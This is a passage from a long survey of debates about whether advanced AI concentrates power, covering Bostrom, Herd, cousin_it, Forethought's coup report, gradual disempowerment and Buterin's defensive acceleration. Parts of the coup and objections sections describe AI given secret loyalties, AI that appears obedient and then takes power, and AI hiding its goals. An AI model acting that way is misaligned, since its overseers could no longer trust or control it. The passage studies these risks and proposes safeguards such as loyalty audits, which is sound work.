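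The table also gives everyone the same *p*, whether there are a hundred actors or a million. A hundred governments would be as dangerous as a million individuals if each government's yearly chance were one in a thousand. That could happen under what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, where whoever strikes first survives and the other side does not, so fear alone gives a normal leader a reason to strike. Taking a weapon away from the public does not reduce this danger. On the other hand, a laboratory can vet the first hundred people who get a new capability, which nobody does once a million people have it.

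Defence also lowers *p*, because a failed attempt isn't a catastrophe. If defenders stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the risk from a million actors drops from 9.5% to 0.1% a year. To bring it down to the risk from a hundred actors with no defence, they would have to stop 99.99%. Whether AI helps defenders do this or mostly helps attackers is an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each weapon.

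Making people less hateful might help less than the formula suggests. Under it, halving *p* for a million actors would cut the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. But Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because he doesn't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation and considers several powers of ten about equally plausible. Halving the number of attackers moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers five powers of ten, the risk falls by about six percentage points.

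### The argument for a monopoly

If fewer actors are always safer, then a single actor is safest, and Felix comes close to this conclusion in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*. He argues that a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker can concentrate on whatever the defender has neglected. Releasing two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several, and someone who can't get a missile past a country's interceptors can put the bomb in a shipping container. Even if society solved the problem of ordinary pathogens, he thinks at least one other weapon would remain, which is all an attacker needs.

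Felix expects the United States and China to nationalise the companies that first build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The two governments could then take over the AI supply chain and keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Ordinary people would still have AI that designs medicines but would refuse to design pathogens.

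Two governments are not a monopoly, though. Each would have weapons that the other couldn't defend against, so Bostrom's Type-2a problem would remain between them. Felix's argument requires them to trust each other, merge their programmes or fight until one wins, and a fight could cause the catastrophe that the monopoly was supposed to prevent.

Felix also answers the worry that selfish members of the ruling group would get rid of everyone else. He says its more generous members could threaten to retaliate, just as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the much stronger United States. The respondent who wrote about firearms and democracy used the same example to argue against him. North Korea's government can threaten its enemies, but its citizens can't threaten their government, and they live under one of the most oppressive regimes in the world. Under Felix's plan, ordinary people would also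 depend on others to make threats for them.

### Could secure power improve its holder?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, goes further than Felix. He had already argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that AI able to improve itself will spread unless someone acts to stop it. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, maintains that absolute power over an obedient ASI would probably make its holder a better person. His argument has several steps:

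1. Most people wish others more good than ill, including most people in power.
2. Rulers have mostly done terrible things because they feared rivals, wanted other people's labour or land, or believed false reports.
3. A ruler whose ASI obeyed only him would be safe from rivals, would need nobody's labour, and could always ask for the truth.
4. People tend to improve when they are safe, well informed and open to criticism, and this ruler would have centuries to do so.

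Herd therefore rejects the saying that power corrupts. He thinks competing for power corrupts people and holding it securely "purifies" them. Like Felix, he expects that a ruler would give up almost nothing by being generous. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1–10%.

One of Herd's examples is the "Ryazan miracle". A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, had so many animals slaughtered that output suffered for years, and eventually killed himself. Herd argues that bad information of this kind, along with greed, caused far more deaths under dictators than cruelty did. The distinction matters because an honest ASI could correct a dictator's false information but not his cruelty. Herd's claim that Russian nobles exploited their serfs out of selfishness and were rarely sadistic is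 less convincing, because he admits that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models.

Herd also argues that wide distribution can't last. A gun gives its owner a fixed amount of power, he writes, but advanced AI is more like "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because people can use it to invent weapons and build better AI. Peace would then require either a good defence against every weapon that anyone might invent or a way to stop people from developing such weapons. As factories and computers become smaller and more efficient, stopping weapons development would take surveillance close to Bostrom's Panopticon, and whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that wide distribution was meant to avoid. Herd mentions that many parties might run the surveillance together, with encryption preventing any of them from abusing it, but nobody has shown that this would work.

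A commenter on the essay objected that Herd had only shown that powerful people hurt others whenever they gain something by it, which is what ordinary evil is. Herd replied that a ruler with ASI would have no profit left to gain. That would remove the desire for rubber or land, but not the desire to be worshipped, to impose a religion or to hurt an old enemy, which ASI would make easier to satisfy. Herd lists some of these dangers himself, including forced adulation and the suppression of cultural progress, but considers them unlikely to be permanent.

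### The debate between Herd and cousin_it

Herd's essay expands on a debate he had on LessWrong in 2026 with a user called cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, and each kept revising his statement to answer the other's before they published both.

cousin_it argued that a ruler's behaviour depends mostly on how much power he has over people. King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, though he was the same man in both places. Herd attributes the horrors in the Congo to the rubber trade, and expects them to end once a ruler has no use for forced labour. cousin_it's answer was that the early United States had little need for the labour of Native Americans either, and being unnecessary didn't protect them. Herd's reply is that the United States wanted their land, whereas someone with whole galaxies at his disposal could easily leave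 people the Earth.

Their disagreement is partly about whether a ruler would ever have enough. If several rulers compete, none can safely settle for what he has, and cousin_it expected those who cared least about ordinary people to win. Herd also thinks that several rival rulers would be more dangerous than one. A single ruler might have plenty to spare, but cousin_it asked why he would use it on existing people when he could create new creatures he liked better.

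cousin_it also made a positive case for spreading power. He pointed out that millions died in famines in India under British rule and that such famines ended with independence. This is good evidence that rulers should have to answer to the people they rule. It isn't evidence for giving everybody dangerous weapons, because independence brought Indians elections and a free press, not an ability to destroy London.

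On weapons, he argued that technology would improve for defenders too. Someone else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. But a cure has to reach people before the virus does, and Herd argued that the defence has to win in every field. In the comments, cousin_it granted that someone might invent a basement weapon that nobody could stop, but he considered this speculative and the danger from overlords much more certain.

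### Who would win, and who could correct them?

Even if secure power improves people, someone has to win it first, and Herd concedes that the struggle for power favours bad people and makes them worse. He thinks, though, that today's powerful people are only modestly worse than average. The outcome depends heavily on how strongly the struggle selects for bad people. Suppose that one person in a hundred is so cruel that no amount of security would improve them. If such people are ten times as likely as others to win absolute power, the chance that the winner is one of them is about 9%, near the top of Herd's range. If they are a hundred times as likely, it is about 50%.

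A monopoly also removes the people who could correct its mistakes. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If it adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. With many countries, people can compare governments, copy the successful ones and flee the worst.

Herd relies on the ASI to correct the ruler. He thinks an honest adviser would tell the ruler when his critics were right, and that a ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it deliberately and wouldn't easily forget having done so. cousin_it expected rulers to choose an AI that agrees with them from the start, since they have always liked yes-men. Herd admits that leaders tend to attract flatterers and to persist with bad decisions. An adviser whom the ruler can reprogram isn't much of a check on him, unlike a court or an election, which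 can remove a ruler who refuses to listen.

Surveillance carries a similar risk even if nobody plans a dictatorship. Bostrom points out that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so a government might have to build its monitoring system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. Designing the system to work only when several independent bodies agree would be a partial safeguard. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. He gives no overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth the danger. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

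Whether a monopoly looks safer than wide access depends heavily on how many attacks defenders can stop. Herd's highest estimate of the chance that a monopoly ends in permanent horror is 10%. This rough comparison assumes that a catastrophe caused by one of many actors would be equally bad. With the illustrative million actors and no defence, the risk of such a catastrophe passes 10% in the second year, and the monopoly looks safer. If defenders stop 99% of attacks, the risk takes about a century to reach 10%. That leaves time to improve the defences or change course, which a tyrant with an obedient ASI might not allow.

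Neither debater wanted this choice. Both would rather that nobody built ASI yet, or that it followed good values instead of anyone's orders. Herd limits his argument to AI that can invent new superweapons or rapidly improve itself. He thinks distributing today's open models widely probably makes the world safer.

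## The case that AI concentrates power in incumbents by default

Felix and Herd both expect someone to win control of the most dangerous AI and hope the winner will be generous. Other writers think power will concentrate in the governments and companies that already lead in AI, even if none of them seeks a monopoly, and that most people would be much worse off. These writers fear concentrated power as much as Verdon does, but they don't share his trust in competition and open models to prevent it, because they think AI will make most people's cooperation unnecessary.

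### Why rulers and companies need people

Weber's point that rulers need a staff that obeys them applies even to dictators, who also need workers to produce the wealth they tax. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that this dependence spreads power across society. The argument that AI could end it has five steps:

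1. Governments and companies need many people to cooperate with them.
2. This gives people leverage, because their refusal is costly.
3. AI and robots become able to do the same work, and their owners can train them to obey.
4. Leaders replace people with AI to save money, to keep up with rivals or to avoid being refused.
5. People lose their leverage, and whoever controls the best AI gains power over them.

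Suppose a president orders 100 officers to arrest the opposition, and the plan fails if even one refuses. If each officer has an independent 95% chance of obeying, the plan has only a 0.6% chance of success (0.95¹⁰⁰). If obedient AI replaces 50 of the officers, the chance rises to 8%. If it replaces 90, the chance is 60%. Real officers watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but the example shows why replacing the last few people in a chain of command can matter more than replacing the first few.

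Strikes work in a similar way. The 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A company of that size can't ignore its staff if they all stop work, but it could if AI did their jobs.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect large firms to hire fewer junior employees first and then automate one level of management after another, until only the top executives are left. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A firm that kept its staff out of kindness would lose to competitors that replaced theirs. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow this. They also think robots are further away than AGI, which suggests soldiers would keep their leverage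 longer than office workers.

Taxpayers have leverage because governments want them to be productive. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from people's work, and closing half its schools would eventually shrink that part by a fifth, costing it 18% of its total revenue. If only 10% came from people's work and the rest came from AI companies, the same closures would cost it 2%, which might be less than it would save. In that case, parents could still vote against the closures, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to keep the schools open.

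Money would also move from workers to owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that income would go to the owners of AI systems, chips, factories and land, unless governments redistributed it.

### How a small lead could become a large one

A runaway lead in AI research would concentrate power further. If AI can do AI research, the first company to automate its research gets better AI, which then does better research and produces still better AI, widening the company's lead over its rivals.

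*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the effect could be abrupt. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms mean that each year AI needs only about a third as much computation to reach the same performance. Together, these amount to more than a tenfold improvement a year. Suppose AI now does 1% as much research as people, and its contribution grows tenfold each year. It would do 10% as much as people after one year, the same amount after two, and ten times as much after three.

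The paper argues that this would probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, with slower gains in fields that rely on expensive or slow experiments, such as drug development. Verdon doubts a fast takeoff for a similar reason.

Now suppose that two AI companies are six months apart, and that automated research makes progress ten times faster. The first company has six months at the higher speed before the second automates its research. By then, the first is ahead by what used to be five years of progress. If the second company speeds up by the same factor, the gap stays the same. The second company can catch up only by copying the leader's discoveries or by progressing faster than the leader.

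Forethought gives other reasons to expect few companies at the frontier. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. A government might also merge the leading projects to keep their work from terrorists and rival states. A company with a large lead could defend it by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors.

Power could also concentrate inside the leading company. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public. If AI progress became ten times faster, a three-month delay would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. As models become more dangerous, companies may restrict their own employees' access too, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, the company may no longer need the employees who would have noticed that exemption.

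### Three ways AI could make coups easier

Forethought's report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which is far beyond what AI could do in April 2025. It identifies three risk factors for a coup that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies are best placed to exploit.

One risk factor is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A head of state could argue that military robots should follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. The developers might train the robots to obey both him and the law without deciding what the robots should do when the two conflict. This is hard to decide in advance because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law says. During a war, the developers would have less time to decide.

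Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an AI company's chief executive, who could influence the systems that build later systems. A government might then deploy AI without knowing where its real loyalty lies. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. They expected it to become easier as AI took over the work of human developers, although detection methods would also improve.

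The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If everyone had the same abilities, they could keep one another in check. A few people with much better AI could plan better than their opponents, and might not at first need support from inside the government or the army. They could also use their AI to gain the other two advantages, for instance by asking it how to persuade a legislature to accept robots that obey the president.

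The risk doesn't depend on a country's political system or on whether AI reliably follows its controllers' wishes. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, and AI that only appears obedient might help the group win and then take power for itself. Competition among several AI companies would reduce the risk but not remove it.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguards: rules about what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to enable more people to stop a coup. Its report says developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. It also says that no single person should command enough military AI to take over a country, and that the army should buy its systems from several independent AI developers. More speculatively, the report suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire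 on a country's own citizens.

AI that refused illegal orders could replace the check that soldiers provide, perhaps more reliably, because every copy of a model has the same training. But that also makes the check fragile, because someone who controls the AI may only have to change one model to remove it, rather than win over thousands of soldiers. The report therefore recommends outside auditors with deep access to the models and their training data, and security strong enough to stop a company's own executives.

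The third group of safeguards includes sharing access to AI, which brings Forethought closer to Verdon. Its recommendations depend on the ability in question:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | At first, only those who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
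| Strategy | Usually the public, or otherwise many groups, including every political party |

Bostrom's fear applies mostly to the first two rows, where wide access could help terrorists. Forethought's answer is to share those abilities with several trusted parties, rather than with everyone or a single actor. It also recommends against merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. The central control Felix wants would leave outsiders unable to check the project's AI.

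A powerful leader might remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that some leaders are opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't plan for years to make it possible. Removing a safeguard would also alarm other powerful people. Because nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power, even ambitious people have a reason to support safeguards now. That reason weakens as it becomes clearer who that will be, so the safeguards are probably easiest to agree on early.

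### Wealth and information

A company or country that leads in AI might also become so rich that it had no need for a coup. 80,000 Hours describes how such a leader could outgrow the rest of the world. A country that produced a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would produce more than half of the total within five years and 99% after about 25. But it would have to keep its monopoly on AI for a long time, and other countries might copy its technology. 80,000 Hours calls this route quite speculative, along with the possibility that the leader claims vast resources in space before anyone else.

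Most people would want to stop such a concentration of power, but they might not understand what was happening until it was too late. 80,000 Hours calls this epistemic interference, though some of it could be unintentional. AI companies and governments may keep their work secret. Change may be too fast for people to follow without the best AI. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour their makers, and leaders could use AI to lobby every legislator individually.

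The profile uses a fictional scenario to show how biased advice might work. A president wants to stop a merger between two companies that would together control 60% of the computing power used for American AI. Economic models from the companies' own AI predict a collapse if he does. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, but the two companies make most of those advisers, which give answers favoring the merger as in the national interest, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

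80,000 Hours doesn't expect bad information to concentrate power by itself, but bad information would make the other routes harder to resist. The experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call power concentration extreme only if a small group uses AI to disempower most people and nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it. Many past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, his allies turned on him or a foreign rival defeated him. AI could make dictatorships less likely to end in these ways by preserving the ruler's goals after his death, replacing his allies and strengthening his army.

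### Losing power without a seizure

Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse don't require anyone to seize power. Ordinary people could end up with little power after managers, ministers and investors each make routine decisions to use AI because it is better or cheaper.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because people influence them deliberately, by voting, boycotting products or going on strike, and because these systems need people to function. In their example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own job. If AI did everyone's work, businesses would have less reason to provide what she wants.

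A company that insisted on human oversight would lose to faster competitors. The winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for the state to protect people's jobs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably and even the poorest become better off, but inequality grows and people have less and less influence on the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford basics such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

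Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass from incumbents to AI systems, whose work would be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise. Today's executives might gain power at first and then lose control along with everyone else.

In Drago and Laine's version, powerful people remain in control but lose their incentive to look after everyone else. They compare this to the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Norway is a well-known exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If the comparison holds, countries that strengthen their institutions before AI replaces workers should do better than those that wait. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that people would also find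 it harder to change society, so inequality is not the only concern.

Writers who take these arguments seriously disagree about how likely this outcome is. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, treats a collapse of democratic institutions after AGI as an unlikely but very bad outcome. *Forging a new AGI social contract* argues that the loss of tax revenue and bargaining power depends on institutional choices, and that reforms to taxes and corporate governance could prevent the worst results.

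### Why competition and open models may not be enough

Keeping open models close behind the leading companies, as Verdon wants, would not restore people's leverage. Ten competing companies can replace their workers with AI as easily as one can, and competition gives them a stronger reason to do it. A dismissed worker can download an open model, but her former employer can use the same model without hiring her back.

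Chip ownership also matters, as Verdon accepts, because it limits how many copies of a model someone can run. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

Someone can accept all of this and still support open models, which would help against epistemic interference. Drago and Laine want AI in the hands of ordinary people, along with stronger democratic institutions and better defences against catastrophes. They hope these defences would weaken the case for central control. They differ from Verdon mainly in thinking people will need political protection as well as access to AI.

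### Objections and replies

AI might stop improving before it can replace most workers, let alone soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit's, for assuming that progress continues without interruption. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. In the same survey, the estimate for a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations was 2116. The survey is weak evidence for either date because the answers differ so much for similar questions.

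The usual reply is that AI can change who has leverage without doing every job. But the military part of the argument would fail if AI stopped improving before it could replace soldiers. If it stopped soon afterwards, slower companies could catch up with the leader, but soldiers wouldn't get their leverage back.

Automating AI research might also speed up progress only slightly. If progress became 1.2 times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth about seven months of progress at the old pace, instead of five years. A single company would then be less likely to dominate, but AI could still replace workers, and high costs could still keep new competitors out.

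Existing institutions might stop a small group from taking over. Voters, journalists, courts and most of today's powerful people would lose out if that happened, so they have good reasons to resist. This is probably the best reason for optimism, because these institutions already exist. But they may respond too slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares progress ten times faster than usual to a world in which people are awake for only 100 minutes a day. It also notes that US regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice. Legislatures could prepare rules in advance, but they would have to act before the danger was obvious.

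Fear of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend, could deter people from using AI to seize power. An army of robots is less attractive if it might turn on its commander. But the deterrent only works if would-be usurpers know about the problem. AI that hid its goals could seem loyal, and someone desperate or overconfident might take the risk anyway. Progress on alignment would also weaken the deterrent, so it could make a coup more tempting unless it also prevents AI from serving one person's illegitimate goals.

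The last objection is that attempts to prevent one power grab may help another. Government oversight, 80,000 Hours notes, makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials. Publicity about the danger could also give people the idea of seizing power, or convince them to do it before someone else does. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours prefers measures that are hard for a power-seeker to misuse, such as transparency and audits for secret loyalties. The audits would need more than one overseer, since a government that controlled all the auditors could decide which loyalties they looked for.

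### How 272 experts ranked the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three.

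The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI safeguards and once assuming they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

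Without new safeguards, power centralisation ranked fourth in average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, a difference too small to matter. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or 11% with pragmatic safeguards. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

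These figures are good evidence that many specialists take the risk seriously, but weaker evidence of its size. The participants were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and experts who agree to answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also report sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks like power centralisation that have no past cases to count.

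The categories are also too broad for the ranking to show whether the experts fear violence from other citizens more than violence from those in power. The study's definition of power centralisation includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting a coup. Weapons and cyberattacks include both lone attackers and governments with autonomous weapons.

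## The case for building defences without a central authority

The usual remedies for dangerous weapons and concentrated power each make the other problem worse. Restricting dangerous AI leaves it with those who already have it, while sharing it widely gives more people the means to attack. Vitalik Buterin proposes making people harder to attack, so that they depend less on a central authority for protection.

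### Defensive acceleration

Buterin wants technology to advance quickly, with the technologies that protect people advancing faster than those that harm them, and he wants defences that don't depend on a central body. He published the idea in November 2023 and restated it just over a year later in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), where he says the name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, wrote that the original essay combined many ideas that people often think are in tension.

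The link between defence and freedom is the most important part of the argument:

1. Where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe.
2. Sooner or later someone offers to protect them, and a protector strong enough to stop the attacks can stay on top permanently.
3. Where defence is easy, people can be safe without such a protector, so free and decentralised societies can last.
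4. Technology that makes defence easier therefore reduces the danger from neighbours and from rulers.

Hobbes would have accepted the first two steps, but Buterin hopes technology can keep people safe without a sovereign.

Buterin's historical models are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose peoples long stayed outside the control of lowland states. He has also contrasted island powers, which he thinks are more likely to be open and democratic, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. But Japan is an island country too, and the Tokugawa shoguns ran a military government there for more than 250 years, so easy defence against foreigners may make freedom possible but isn't enough to produce it.

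Buterin rejects three simpler positions. Spreading AI without favouring defence, as some supporters of decentralised AI propose, may avoid a dictatorship but leaves attack easy. Central control, with Bostrom's neck tags as the extreme case, relies on the centre being safe. Buterin's counterexample is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He also suspects that government-funded research started the pandemic, though this remains disputed. He argues that slowing all technology would delay its benefits and be unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead, though he grants that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far.

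### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. One example of physical defence in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) is Starlink, a satellite network that can keep people online when an attacker destroys the local cables and masts.

His biological example is a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, but most buildings already filter their air. People carry pocket testers that detect the virus in a breath, and 60% of them follow basic advice to put on a mask if the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak dies out within two months.

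The case depends on the effects of partial measures multiplying. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that, the number is 1.5, and the outbreak still grows. If 60% of people follow the advice and this makes them 80% less likely to pass the virus on, the number without filters is 1.56, which is also too high. Together, the two measures bring it down to 0.78, so 100 cases lead to 78, then 61, and the outbreak shrinks without anyone forcing the other 40% to follow the advice.

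Formal verification is one of his technologies for cyber defence. A programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of errors hackers could exploit. The proof covers only what the specification mentions, so an attacker can still trick an employee into handing over a password.

For information defence, Buterin praises Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, so a large group with one viewpoint can't publish a note by itself, and no official decides what is true.

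### If there isn't enough time

Buterin says the best objection to his original essay came from people who work on AI safety. They told him his plan might work over half a century, but AGI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. Attack tools can also spread faster than defences. Anyone can download a model in an afternoon, whereas builders have to install air filters one building at a time. If they upgraded 5% of buildings a year, only 30% would have filters after those six years.

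His reply is that society might need to slow the dangerous technologies as well, and he proposes two ways. The milder one is liability, which he prefers to detailed rules because they go out of date. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very capable model with a reported training cost of $6 million.

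Buterin would first hold the user liable for harm, because the user decides what the AI does. He thinks this would favour AI that stays under a person's control, without pushing companies to close their models or spy on customers. But a user who causes a catastrophe could never pay for the damage, so he would also extend liability to developers and to companies that run models for others. He would even include the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. If an AI hacked a laboratory's DNA synthesiser and made a pathogen with it, the laboratory would owe damages. That would give every laboratory a reason to secure its machines, but it would also punish some victims of very skilled attackers.

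If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer laptops, would contain a lock that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three withheld its signature, every locked chip in the world would stop working.

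According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the largest training runs use about 4.5 times as much computation each year. At that rate, a 90% cut in computation would undo about a year and a half of growth, and a 99% cut about three years. The lock could also cause an unplanned shutdown. If each body had a 0.1% chance of missing its signature in any week, the chance of such a shutdown would be 14% a year.

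Three organisations would be able to turn off most of the world's AI, but only all at once, because the same signatures would work on every chip. Their power resembles the central authority that Buterin wants to avoid, but they couldn't shut down one country or exempt an army. The lack of exemptions matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and safety laws normally exempt them. A government that made its own chips could still leave out the lock, so the scheme is most practical while a few companies dominate the hardware supply chain, which Verdon sees as a weakness.

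### A corridor between too little state and too much

Buterin mostly wants people to depend less on a protector. Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists behind the "narrow corridor", think freedom also needs a strong state. The corridor is a diagonal band on a graph of society's power against the state's, where the two are roughly in balance. On one side is the despotic Leviathan, a state that overpowers society, and on the other is the absent Leviathan, a state too weak relative to society.

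A country stays in the corridor only if state and society both keep growing stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. A state that gains new powers needs citizens who organise to control them, and those citizens then demand more from the state. AI could upset this balance by strengthening one side faster than the other. If the state's power grew by 20% a year and society's by 10%, the ratio between them would double in eight years, even though both were growing.

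*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI ratings to plot countries on such a graph and compares the results with the book's examples:

| Type of state | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shackled Leviathan | Strong, with a society that can check it | United Kingdom, United States |
| Despotic Leviathan | Strong and unchecked | China after 1949, Iran after 1979 |
| Absent Leviathan | Too weak to keep order | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
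| Paper Leviathan | Looks like a state but can do little | Colombia |

The ratings mostly match the book, which is weak support for the theory because the models were probably trained on text about it. The ratings also contain mistakes. For example, they show the Congo's state power peaking under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu didn't take power until 1965. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how close a country is to the edge of the corridor, so we can use the theory to describe how AI might push a country out but not to predict when.

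Bullock and colleagues describe three ways in which AGI could move a country across the graph. It could take over decisions that officials now make with some discretion. A benefits officer can overlook a late form from someone who has just left hospital, while an automated system might reject every late form. AGI could also change how agencies work by replacing many officials who handle separate cases with one system that handles them all. Whoever controls that system could then change every decision at once. Finally, it could change how citizens influence the government, for example by helping someone write a detailed response to a proposed law or helping a lobbyist submit a million fake responses.

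These changes could strengthen the state too much, but governments may also fail to use AI while everyone else does. Bullock and colleagues cite a study of a tax department that used AI to identify fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that bad actors will get ahead of a government that adopts AI too slowly, but that adopting it too quickly and without safeguards could lead to AI surveillance.

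Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, human oversight of automated decisions, rules that adapt as AI changes, and tools that protect privacy. Buterin would support much of this, but his plan doesn't account for which side of the corridor a country is on. Encryption strengthens citizens against the police, which could move China towards the corridor, but it could also make kidnappers safer in a country where the police can barely investigate them.

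### Can anyone steer progress?

Buterin and Verdon debated in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), which first aired on 25 March. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and Shaw Walters, founder of the software company Eliza Labs, joined them.

Both men fear that a few people or companies will control AI. Verdon had cited OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023 as a warning about concentrated control, and Fortune (2023) quotes Buterin complaining that the company had centralised power in "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people". Both also want open alternatives to the big companies' models. According to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Buterin thinks a single actor in control of frontier AI would be as dangerous as a nuclear monopoly, while Verdon thinks broad, competitive progress spreads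 power faster than rules or technical designs can concentrate it. That article relays another outlet's report without quoting the recording, so it is a rough guide to what they said.

Verdon and Buterin disagree about whether anyone can choose the direction of progress. The programme's notes summarise Verdon's side as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". Buterin had described his approach in a February post as "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

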